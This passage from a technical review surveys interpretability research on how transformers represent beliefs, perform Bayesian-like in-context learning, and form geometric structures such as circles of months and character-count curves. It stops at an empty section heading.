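Bayesian updating is a chain in which each belief depends on the one before. The attention step of a transformer works on all positions at once, and a single layer of it can only add up a separate contribution from each earlier symbol. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what beliefs would look like under this restriction. The network starts from the long-run odds and adds one correction per symbol:

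belief = P(state) + Σₛ [P(state | symbol at position *s*) − P(state)].

In the coin example, a head on the last toss adds 0.12 to the starting probability of 0.5. A head one toss earlier adds only 0.4 times as much, because the tosser has had another chance to swap, and the factor is 0.4 again for each further step back. The sums come close to the exact beliefs but do not match them:

| Tosses | Exact belief in coin A | Sum of corrections |
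|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Head, tail | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Head, head | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Long run of heads | 0.65 | 0.70 |

A one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 should therefore contain two fractals, one formed by these sums just after the attention step and the correct one at the end. Piotrowski and colleagues found both. The ordinary units after attention transform the first fractal into the second.

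Under the formula, a symbol's influence is multiplied by 1 − 3*x* with each step back, where *x* is the chance of moving to each of the other two states. The trained network's attention decayed at this rate. When *x* is more than a third, the factor is negative, so a symbol that favours a state counts against it one step later. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a network with one attention head (one set of attention weights) should be unable to reproduce this reversal. One-head networks did perform worse, and adding a second head that contributed with the opposite sign solved the problem.

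Piotrowski and colleagues noticed the decay in a trained network before they adopted the sum of corrections as a working assumption, so the decay is weak evidence for it. The relations they then derived between the attention weights and the vectors that attention adds are better evidence. These relations held, except for a discrepancy of scale in the first two positions. The match with the intermediate fractal was close when each state produced its favourite symbol 20 to 60 per cent of the time, and gradually worsened outside that range. The 2024 process, at 85 per cent, is outside it. Nobody has derived the bending that the later units produce.

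Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer on a different three-state process and found that it too used a shortcut instead of the chain of updates. Its attention fell mostly on a few recent symbols, and its output weights almost exactly matched those of the best predictor that takes a weighted sum over the last eight symbols. In Marr's terms, the belief state belongs to the computational level, and the chain of updates is only one algorithm for reaching it. A theory of the task is enough to calculate the ideal belief, but predicting the network's approximation required knowing its architecture.

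### Separate beliefs about separate parts

Suppose two people in different rooms are each tossing coins in the way described. There are four combinations of coins, so a belief about all of them needs three probabilities (the fourth follows because they add up to 1). If the rooms are independent, two are enough, one for each room. The saving grows quickly with the number of parts. Five independent parts with three states each have 243 joint states, so a joint belief needs 242 numbers, while separate beliefs need only 10.

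Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which form networks use. They ran five small processes side by side, three versions of Mess3 and two of a related kind, and gave each combination of the five outputs its own arbitrary symbol, 432 in total. Nothing in the data showed that each symbol had five components. Only 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the trained transformer's activations, whereas joint beliefs would have needed 135. The beliefs about the five parts lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. In 2024 Shai and colleagues wrote that their findings strongly suggested a perfect predictor needs as many dimensions as the smallest generating process has states. That number now looks far too high for processes made of separate parts.

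Storing a separate belief about each part loses no information as long as the parts are *conditionally independent*. This means that the parts may influence one another, but once the observer has seen the symbol, learning about one part gives no further information about the others. The researchers broke this condition by replacing some symbols with random ones. A real symbol gives information about all five parts, while a random one gives none. Because the observer can't tell which kind it has seen, its beliefs about the parts become linked, and storing them separately makes the predictions worse.

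The networks still learned the separate representation at first. Within a few hundred training steps, their activations had shrunk to about 10 dimensions, regardless of the noise level. With a lot of noise, they later spread into more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy, while with little noise they stayed as they were. The ideal solution doesn't explain why the high-noise networks used fewer dimensions first. The theory of the task supplied two precise candidates, the separate and joint representations, and the experiments showed that training favours the separate one even when it is worse. Recurrent networks showed a similar but less consistent bias.

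### Text from an unknown generator

The processes so far were all small, and the researchers had written them themselves. Shai and colleagues point out that any collection of text can be treated as the output of some hidden Markov model, if the model can have infinitely many states. The theory that a network tracks beliefs about hidden states is therefore very general, but we can't use it to predict anything definite about English until someone specifies the states, and nobody can list them all. The beliefs would also have too many dimensions to fit in the residual stream, so a language model would have to compress them. One way may be to store beliefs about separate parts of the process separately.

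Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided the problem by adding a hidden state to ordinary text. The language model Gemma-2-2B generated 400,000 short documents while a program shifted its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to a neighbouring one. These shifts slightly changed the model's word choices. Jerpelea could calculate the probability of those choices under each direction, and so could calculate the correct beliefs about the hidden direction exactly.

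A much smaller transformer, trained from scratch on this text, tracked them moderately well (*R*² = 0.49). Its activations identified the current direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the exact beliefs. Most of this came from recognising the directions, and little from knowing the ring. A control network, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, reached an *R*² of 0.41 on the same documents. As the theory implies, the two networks did equally well before the first change of direction in each document, where knowing the ring is no use. Out of 2,520 possible orders, the average activations for the eight directions fitted a circle best in the true order in the first network, but not in the controls. Jerpelea did not test whether the network uses any of this information.

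Researchers have also studied full-size language models by putting examples from a known process in the prompt and letting the model infer the process. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. As the average varied from 300 to 700, the model's activations moved along a curve rather than a straight line. Moving the activations to the midpoint of the straight line between the two ends produced predictions centred on 500 but much too spread out. Following the curve largely avoided this. Sarfati and colleagues take the result as evidence against purely linear accounts, but it could also fit an account in which activations represent probabilities linearly. The midpoint between near-certainty of 300 and near-certainty of 700 would then represent an even mixture of the two, which is very spread out.

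Dai and colleagues gave twelve language models sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. The language models' predictions generally approached the ideal as the sequences grew longer, but no single algorithm matched those predictions throughout. Probes also found information in early layers that the later layers bypassed.

The evidence from ordinary text is weaker. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity fills a triangle or its three-dimensional counterpart, as beliefs about three or four states would. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, the position inside the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature could. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. Only one of the five also responded to steering. Its corners seemed to stand for first, second and third person. Its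 steering score was 0.42, not far above the 0.36 of the best random group, and its advantage in prediction disappeared away from the corners, where a belief that mixes several possibilities would lie. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and says that confirming them would need text with reliable labels for the hidden state.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) used a language model's ratings instead of such labels. After each sentence of a story, they asked the model to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was from 0 to 10. Linear probes on the activations predicted the ratings, which changed smoothly as the story went on, and steering the activations shifted the ratings. But the ratings are the model's own answers, and without a known process behind the story, nobody can calculate what they should have been.

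## Learning from examples in the prompt as Bayesian inference

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. This ability is called *in-context learning*. For example, given "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", a model will probably continue with "maison", although the prompt doesn't mention French or translation. Developers did not write this ability into the training objective.

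One explanation is that predicting a text well requires working out what kind of text it is. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of this idea, which Xie and others proposed in 2021. On that account, by learning to keep long passages coherent during training, a model also learns to infer the hidden theme that the examples share, implicitly and by Bayes's rule. The prompt then works like the coin tosses that update a belief state, except that the hidden cause, the task, stays fixed. But applying Bayes's rule requires a starting list of possible tasks, and there is more than one reasonable list.

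### Old urns and new urns

Suppose someone draws balls from an urn, putting each one back, and a network has to predict the colour of the next ball. Before training, researchers fill a fixed number of urns with random mixtures of colours. Each training sequence comes from one of these urns, picked at random, and has no label identifying the urn.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, compared transformers trained on such sequences with two Bayesian predictors. The *memorising predictor* considers only the urns used in training. It works out how probable each urn is, given the balls so far, and averages their contents:

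P(next colour) = Σ P(urn | balls so far) × P(next colour | urn).

The *generalising predictor* considers every possible mixture, all equally likely at the start. For this it only needs to count:

P(next colour) = (number of that colour so far + 1) / (number of balls so far + number of colours).

Suppose there were two training urns, one with 80 per cent red balls and the other with 20 per cent, with the rest blue in each. After six red and four blue draws, the first urn is 16 times as likely as the second, so the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2, or 0.76. The generalising predictor gives it 7/12, or 0.58.

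| Balls so far | Memorising: next is red | Generalising: next is red |
|---|---|---|
| 3 red, 1 blue | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 6 red, 4 blue | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 60 red, 40 blue | 0.80 | 0.60 |

If the balls come from the 80 per cent urn, the memorising predictor gets close to the truth after only four of them. If they come from a new urn with 60 per cent red, it settles on 80 per cent and never recovers, while the generalising predictor gets there by counting. (The memorising predictor remembers urns, not sequences.)

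The memorising predictor is the ideal solution on the training data, because every training sequence comes from one of the old urns. This alone doesn't explain two earlier findings. Some researchers had found that transformers trained on enough different tasks behave like the generalising predictor, and some had called this behaviour non-Bayesian for that reason. Others had found that a network may generalise at first and then switch to memorising with further training.

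### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues added a preference for simplicity. The counting rule is the same short program however many urns there are, but the memorising predictor needs a table of every urn. They treated training as a second Bayesian inference, this time about which predictor to use, in which simpler predictors start with better odds and each training step adds evidence. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

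η = γ*N*^(1−α) × Δ*L* − Δ*K*.

Here *N* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising predictor's average penalty is on the training data, and Δ*K* is how much more complex that predictor is. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and tables with several standard programs, taking the size of the smallest file, and raising it to a power β. The exponent 1 − α accounts for networks learning less and less from each additional step. The network's output should then be a mixture of the two predictors, with a weight on memorising of 1 / (1 + e^(−η)).

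With the invented values γ = 1, α = 0.5, Δ*L* = 0.05 and Δ*K* = 5, η after 2,500 steps is 50 × 0.05 − 5 = −2.5, so memorising has a weight of 0.08. The two predictors have equal weight at 10,000 steps, and memorising has a weight of 0.99 at 40,000. If there are more urns and Δ*K* rises to 10, the weights don't become equal until 40,000 steps. More urns also resemble the full range of mixtures more closely, which shrinks Δ*L* and delays the change further. The same trade-off therefore accounts for both earlier findings. A network with few tasks memorises almost at once, one with a moderate number generalises first and memorises later, and one with very many may still be generalising when training ends.

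### How well the formula fitted

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula in two settings besides the urns. In one, each prompt listed pairs of inputs and outputs related by a hidden linear rule plus noise. The memorising predictor averages over the rules used in training, and the generalising one fits a new rule by ridge regression. In the other, each prompt listed noisy items with labels, followed by an unlabelled item that matched one of them. The memorising predictor uses the item's label from training, not the labels in the prompt, while the generalising one copies the label of the closest match in the prompt.

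The researchers trained small transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks, usually for 100,000 steps, and repeated this for 72 combinations of setting, prompt length, network width and number of dimensions. For each combination they chose α, β and γ to fit the networks' outputs in 80 per cent of the conditions and checked the formula on the remaining 20 per cent. They never used the networks' weights. On average the formula explained 97 per cent of the variance in the outputs for linear rules (*R*² = 0.97), matched 92 per cent of the classifications, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the outputs for urns. The researchers also measured how close the networks' outputs were to the memorising predictor's. They had not fitted the formula to this measure, but the weight it gave to memorising correlated with it at 0.98 or better.

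The fit is impressive for a formula with three adjustable numbers, but some of it depends on choices the researchers made after seeing the results. The formula doesn't apply at the very start of training, and they chose the cut-off by rule of thumb. In three of the classification conditions, memorising a few items was about as complex as copying a label when measured by compressed file size, but memorising was evidently easier for the transformers. The fit became good after the researchers multiplied the size of the copying program by five. File size is at best a rough guide to what is simple for a transformer. All the fits also concern sequences from familiar tasks, not new ones.

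New predictions are a better test of the formula. It implies that the time before a network switches to memorising should grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and in the urn experiments it did. Checking this took up to 10 million training steps, and the last two networks switched more slowly than predicted. With a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), some networks also stopped partway between the predictors, although the formula implies that they should end at memorising. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought them closer to memorising, but only under some training conditions.

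As with the XOR process, the same predictions can come from different beliefs. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) distinguished such cases by having a network generate many long continuations of a prompt. Certainty that a coin is fair would produce continuations that are each about half heads, while an even split between a two-headed and a two-tailed coin would produce continuations of all heads or all tails. This test also showed networks moving from memorising to generalising as the number of tasks grew. At intermediate numbers of tasks, they generalised first and memorised later.

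### Circuits for counting and for recognising

The Bayesian formula doesn't describe the parts of the network. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined those parts in two-layer transformers trained on *Markov chains*, sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Each chain used ten symbols and had its own probabilities for which symbol follows which. A network could memorise the training chains or generalise to new ones, and it could use the frequencies of single symbols or of neighbouring pairs. The researchers found a circuit for each of the four combinations by ablating one connection at a time.

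The best generalising circuit is an *induction head*, which researchers had already found in large language models. Suppose the sequence so far is A C B A C D A.

1. The first attention layer copies into each position the symbol just before it, so both Cs now carry a note of the A that preceded them.
2. At the final A, the second attention layer looks for positions carrying a note of an A, and finds the two Cs.
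3. It averages the symbols at those positions, so the network predicts C.

In a longer sequence, where different symbols follow A at different times, this average gives the proportion of times each symbol follows A. The circuit therefore works on chains the network wasn't trained on.

Gibson and colleagues call the memorising circuit a *task recognition head*. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a code. The second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence into a list of numbers, the *task vector*, and the units after it combine this vector with the current symbol to look up the chain's odds for the next symbol. When the researchers gave a network a sequence from one chain but swapped in the task vector from another, the network predicted using the second chain's odds. Linear probes suggested that the task vector holds the probability of each training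 chain rather than the pair frequencies, so the Bayesian description of memorising applies to the network's internal workings as well as its outputs.

The circuits also explain the timing of the changes, which the formula does not. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised them without first forming an induction head. Above that number the induction head formed first, because memorising takes longer as chains are added, while the induction head takes about the same time to form. Training strengthens whichever circuit gets ahead, because it makes better predictions, and holds back the other. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains that differed only in their random starting weights, some formed an induction head early and the rest had not formed one after 50,000 steps. The formula has no term for the starting weights, so it predicts the same mixture for all 64.

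Gibson and colleagues tested the race idea by slowing only the growth of the induction head, which roughly doubled the number of chains at which the change occurred. Giving the model the chain's identity to speed up memorising raised that number tenfold. Slowing the induction head changed neither the data nor the complexity of the two predictors, so Wurgaft's formula could account for the doubling only if its constants were refitted.

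Above the first threshold, the networks generalised first and memorised later, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found in their own settings. The delay before memorising grew so steeply with the number of chains that the researchers expect no memorising beyond about 7,000 chains. They attribute this limit mainly to how many chains the task vector and the units that read it can handle. The limit is an extrapolation, and a network that has not yet memorised might still do so later.

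The researchers also worked out why an induction head forms, given that neither of its two steps is much use without the other. In these random chains, a sequence is slightly more likely than chance to return to the symbol it has just left. Training therefore slightly favors attention to the previous symbol in the first layer, and another weak regularity starts the matching step. When they removed the first regularity from the data, attention to the previous symbol grew more slowly at the start, as their theory predicted.

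However, a circuit account of one network may not apply to another. The transformers that learned about urns had a single layer and never formed an induction head, yet they also generalised and then memorised, so the loss of an induction head cannot be the general explanation for that change. Generalising does not require an induction head either. When Gibson and colleagues prevented the second layer from searching for matches, task recognition heads with a large enough task vector also learned to generalise, provided the training data were diverse. The Bayesian account covers all these networks, whichever circuit they use.

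### The martingale test

The main objection concerns large language models, whose training tasks nobody can list. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that any Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the examples carries no information. Suppose a clinical trial has results for 50 patients out of 100, and a model predicts the rest. It should give patient 100 the same chance of recovery whether it makes that prediction now or first invents results for patients 51 to 99, as long as one averages over many sets of invented results. The invented results contain no new information. In symbols,

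P(*z*ₙ₊₁ = *z* | *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ) = P(*z*ₙ₊ₖ = *z* | *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ)

for every *k*. This is the *martingale property*.

The generalising predictor has this property. After six red balls and four blue, it gives red a probability of 7/12. If it then generates a red ball, the probability of red rises to 8/13, and if it generates a blue one, the probability falls to 7/13. The average, weighted by how likely it is to generate each colour, is 7/12 × 8/13 + 5/12 × 7/13 = 7/12.

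Falck and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, lists of coin tosses, numbers from a bell curve, or short descriptions of patients, and tested whether their continuations were consistent with Bayesian inference. After 50 tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. More models failed when they generated 100. With bell-curve numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on the shorter continuations, and both models tested on the patient descriptions failed. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

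The failures on long continuations are the weaker evidence because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small errors accumulate. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step will do so in 22 per cent of 25-step continuations and 63 per cent of 100-step ones. The bell-curve failures are harder to explain away, and they rule out exact Bayesian inference.

Passing the martingale test exactly is a demanding standard, though, and Wurgaft's formula narrowly fails it too, even though it predicts networks' outputs closely. The formula keeps the weights on the two predictors fixed after training, whereas a full Bayesian would keep updating them while reading the prompt. In the urn example with equal weights, the mixture gives red a probability of 0.6740, but after one more ball is sampled from the mixture's own prediction, that probability averages 0.6725.

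### How far large models depart from it

Gupta and colleagues looked at what goes wrong with coin tosses. The models they tested began with a bias towards heads, and those without further training to follow instructions mostly kept to it even when the prompt stated the coin's true odds. Actual tosses changed their predictions much more. When the researchers switched a coin from 75 per cent heads to 25 per cent halfway through, the predictions followed a Bayesian rule that gradually discounts older tosses:

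heads count → γ × heads count + 1 if the new toss is heads,

and likewise for tails, with γ (a different constant from the one in Wurgaft's formula) slightly below 1. They blame most of the error on the models' starting assumptions and not on how the models update them.

A rule of this kind passes the martingale test, because a toss sampled from its own predictions leaves the next prediction unchanged on average, but the order of the tosses still matters. With γ = 0.9 and both counts starting at 1, the probability of heads is 0.49 after a head followed by a tail, and 0.51 after a tail followed by a head. Discounting older tosses is right for someone who suspects that the coin may change, and recent words often do matter more in ordinary text. That may be why the models discount, but Gupta and colleagues fitted γ to each model's behaviour, so this explanation remains untested without an independent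 measure of how fast things change in the training text.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction and measure how much worse the predictions become. After 256 coin tosses, and with a small uniform probability mixed into their predictions, two Qwen2.5 models did only 0.020 and 0.011 bits worse per toss than the Bayesian predictor. For comparison, the outcome of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit. Simple counting would do nearly as well after that many tosses, so the small gap is weak evidence of Bayesian inference in particular. The better evidence comes from short prompts, where the models were clearly closer to the Bayesian predictor than to raw frequencies, which give a symbol zero probability until it has appeared.

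Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly in one text. In their main example, the model's average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled, whereas a Bayesian predictor's average probabilities would never drift. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that settling is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it.

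Wurgaft and colleagues think the useful question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. This is reasonable as long as researchers can check the assumptions, as they could with the urns because they knew every training task. They mostly can't check them for a large language model, and a critic may fairly reply that some set of assumptions will fit almost any behaviour. Ku and colleagues make the more modest claim that a Bayesian model can be useful even for a system that follows it only roughly.

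Newer models do not update exactly either. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gave models a set of hypotheses, their starting probabilities and some evidence, and asked for the revised probabilities. Without written reasoning, models of several families and release years were inaccurate in both test environments, one of which was based on the game of twenty questions. The three models tested with reasoning came much closer to the correct answers when they used it, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B, was mostly consistent for up to ten rounds of evidence. Stating beliefs is a different skill from the in-context learning measured in the urn experiments, where the model only had to predict what came next.

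## Why language models place months on a circle

Counts of how often two words appear near each other are enough to predict some of the most striking shapes inside language models. Anyone can make these counts for ordinary text, even though nobody can write down the hidden process behind it or list the tasks it contains.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for groups of related features. In one group, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order, and in another the months did. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted such loops in three dimensions and found that they also weave up and down. The years of the twentieth century lie in order along a similarly bending curve.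 *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) reports that linear probes can recover latitude, longitude and dates from Llama-2's activations on the names of places and events.

The year is a cycle, but a language model receives only text. An explanation of why the model places months on a circle therefore has to show how the cycle gets from the world into the text, and from the text into the model's activations.

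### A table of word pairs

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, begin with *word embeddings*. These come from older and simpler systems such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, whatever sentence it appears in. Such systems learn only from *co-occurrence*, meaning how often two words appear within a few words of each other. If P(*i*, *j*) is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* together, and P(*i*) and P(*j*) are their separate probabilities, the table that matters has the entries

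*M*(*i*, *j*) = [P(*i*, *j*) − P(*i*)P(*j*)] / ½[P(*i*, *j*) + P(*i*)P(*j*)].

An entry is 0 if the two words appear together as often as chance predicts, 0.67 if they do so twice as often, and −2 if they never do.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that training word2vec is nearly equivalent to choosing a vector for each word so that the product of any two vectors reproduces the table's entry for those words. When the vectors have a limited number of coordinates, the best ones keep only the table's strongest patterns. A pattern (an eigenvector) is a list of numbers, one for each word, and multiplying the table by this list returns the same list multiplied by a constant, called the pattern's strength. A word's coordinates are its numbers in the strongest patterns, each multiplied by the square root of that pattern's strength.

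### The twelve months

Suppose the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and February then have the same entry as November and December, which is roughly true of real text. Each row of the table for months is the row above shifted one place, with the last entry moved to the front.

Multiplying this table by a wave adds up shifted copies of the wave. A shift of *d* months forwards has the same weight as a shift of *d* months backwards, and

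cos(*x* + *y*) + cos(*x* − *y*) = 2 cos *x* cos *y*,

so each pair of shifted copies adds up to a multiple of the original wave. The waves are therefore the table's patterns, for much the same reason that they suit modular addition. If *C*(*d*) is the entry for months *d* apart, the wave that goes round *k* times a year has the strength

λₖ = Σ *C*(*d*) cos(2π*kd*/12),

where the sum runs over all twelve shifts, from 0 to 11.

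Karkada and colleagues found that the entries fall off roughly exponentially as the gap between months grows. If they halve with each extra month (an invented rate), and we count the connection the long way round the year as well, the strengths are:

| Cycles per year | Strength | Turn from one month to the next | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 30° | 43% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 60° | 22% |
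| 3 | 0.60 | 90° | 13% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 120° | 10% |
| 5 | 0.35 | 150° | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 180° | 4% |

Every wave except the last comes as a sine and a cosine of equal strength. Plotting the strongest pair against each other puts the months on a circle in calendar order. Adding a third dimension, a wave that rises and falls twice a year, bends the circle into a saddle that researchers call a Pringle. Fast waves are weak because they give very different values to neighbouring months, which have the strongest association.

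Years don't wrap around, so the calculation for them is harder, but the result is similar. The waves no longer fit a whole number of times into the range of years. The strongest ones trace an open horseshoe, and the weaker ones add ripples to it. For places, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map.

This also explains why linear probes work. A probe computes a weighted sum, and a steadily rising quantity such as the year is close to a weighted sum of slow waves. Karkada and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probe's squared error that shrinks roughly as 1/*r* for years and 1/√*r* for places, where *r* is the number of coordinates the probe can use. So a probe can read the year accurately even though the years do not lie along a straight line.

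### How the predictions fared

Karkada and colleagues built embeddings for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, and the months and years formed the predicted shapes. The curve for years had small kinks at the two world wars, which so many articles discuss that those years don't fit the pattern of the others. This match mainly tests whether the table has the assumed symmetry, because the researchers calculated the embeddings directly from the table instead of training a system on text.

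The language model Gemma 2 2B is a better test because it learned from text rather than the table. The researchers gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January", and its activations closely matched the shapes they had calculated from Wikipedia. The match was not exact, partly because Gemma splits years into digits, which gave 1735, 1835 and 1935 similar activations. The strongest pattern for the American states separated one-token names from two-token names, and the researchers left it out of the comparison. "May" lay off the circle in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, but in Gemma, a prompt that made the meaning clear moved it towards its place on the circle, which a theory that gives each word one fixed position cannot explain.

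The theory explained the circles after researchers had already seen them. But it also made new predictions that held in the Wikipedia embeddings, including the exact curves produced by plotting any two of the patterns for years against each other. Storan, Tolias and Miolane repeated the analysis for months on a much smaller collection of text (*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, 2026). The median turn from one month to the next was 31° on the first circle and 66° on the second, compared with the predicted 30° and 60°.

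Storan and colleagues also extended the theory to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, moving two chords up or down in pitch together, or turning both upside down so that major and minor swap, roughly preserves how often they occur near each other. From this, the theory predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords. Embeddings made from 371 chorales matched the prediction almost perfectly (a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is exact). The match was 0.91 for a network trained on chord sequences, but this is weaker evidence because the team estimated the statistics from the network's own activations.

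Nobody has proved that a transformer must arrange words as word2vec does. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the average effect of attention over a body of text correlates strongly with co-occurrence, which may partly explain why a transformer would do so. The paper also points out that theories like Karkada's describe a fixed arrangement and do not explain how successive layers transform it.

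### Removing the months' own statistics

The circle does not come only from how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues describe testing this by removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the table. They set the entry for every pair of months to 0, the value for words that appear together only as often as chance predicts. In embeddings with 1,000 coordinates per word, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the products of their vectors came close to the erased entries.

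The circle survived because many other words also depend on the time of year. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". Suppose that 1,200 words, including the months, are spread evenly over the year, and that the entry for two words is proportional to the cosine of the angle between their dates. The strength of the yearly wave is then proportional to the number of words. The twelve months account for 12/1,200 of it, so erasing their entries can weaken the wave by only about 1 per cent. With 1,000 coordinates, the embeddings keep the strong patterns and lose most of the fine detail, including most of the erasure. They could reproduce the zeros as well if they had a coordinate for every word in the vocabulary.

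A smaller test supports this explanation. The researchers made embeddings from only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the months' own entries erased, and recovered the order of the months. Using the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead did not recover it. The researchers had picked the seasonal words for their similarity to the months, so it is unsurprising that these words carry the information, but notable that ten were enough.

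Karkada and colleagues explain the pattern with a hidden variable *t*, the time of year:

P(word | *t*) = P(word) × [1 + *g*(*t* − the word's own season)],

where *g* is largest at zero and falls off on both sides. If words are otherwise independent of one another, the association between any two depends only on the gap between their seasons. The symmetry that the theory began by assuming now follows from a fact about the world, which is that the seasons affect what people write about. As with the hidden coin, one unseen cause leaves traces in many observations. But a circle of months is not a belief state. It shows where each month lies in the year, not how probable the model thinks each season is.

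### Having a circle and using it

The counts do not show what a model does with the circle. Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 right and Mistral 7B got 125, but GPT-2 got only 10, although it has the circle too. In the two better models, the researchers moved the activations for a day or month to another point on the circle and replaced everything else in that layer with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did.

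In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months with ordinary addition, not the rotation around the circle that someone who knew about modular addition might expect. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from this question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Copying from questions whose answer was September could produce either 9 or 21, depending on what the numbers in the question added up to, so the model had not yet taken the remainder.

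The model uses the same 28 units in one layer to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Disabling them cut its accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent. These units do use waves, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic, rather than 12. Later layers can still get the month in the question from the circle, as the earlier interventions suggest, even if the addition happens elsewhere. No one would have predicted this method from the task of adding months or from the circle.

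The space between points on the circle may not mean anything either. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most about 6°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and a phrase such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activation along the circle hardly changed the model's prediction of when a train would leave. Pushing it in a different direction, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary text, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. These results are consistent with the co-occurrence theory, which predicts positions only for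 the words themselves, but a smooth circle drawn through seven points can suggest that the model represents the times between them even if it doesn't.

### How a model knows when to break a line

A study that starts from the mechanism can show what a curve is for. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed width. In one example the limit is 50 characters and the line so far has 42. The word "tin" would bring it to 46, so it fits, while "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. The model receives tokens with no indication of their length, so it has to learn how long each one is. It then works in three steps:

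1. *Count the characters.* Several attention heads together produce an estimate of the characters used so far. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a rippled curve, almost entirely within six dimensions.
2. *Compare the count with the width of earlier lines.* Other heads rotate one curve against the other so that they line up when the count is slightly below the width. Each head responds at a different distance from the edge. One of them, on its own, cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but together they can.
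3. *Compare the space left with the next word.* The model represents these two lengths in directions nearly at right angles, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

A linear probe recovers the character count well (*R*² = 0.985), even though the model stores the count along a curve rather than a single line. To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers replaced the activations for the true count with the average activations for another count, and the prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Ablating the six dimensions substantially harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

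The mechanism also led to a prediction about errors. Heads that normally look back to the previous line break sometimes attend instead to "@@", a marker used in records of code changes. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the example without changing the line's length, the model no longer reliably predicted the break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only moderate effects, and the most disruptive were largely code symbols or other separators. Nothing in the task explains this mistake, and a table of word pairs would not have predicted it.

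### Whether data statistics give Marr's "why"

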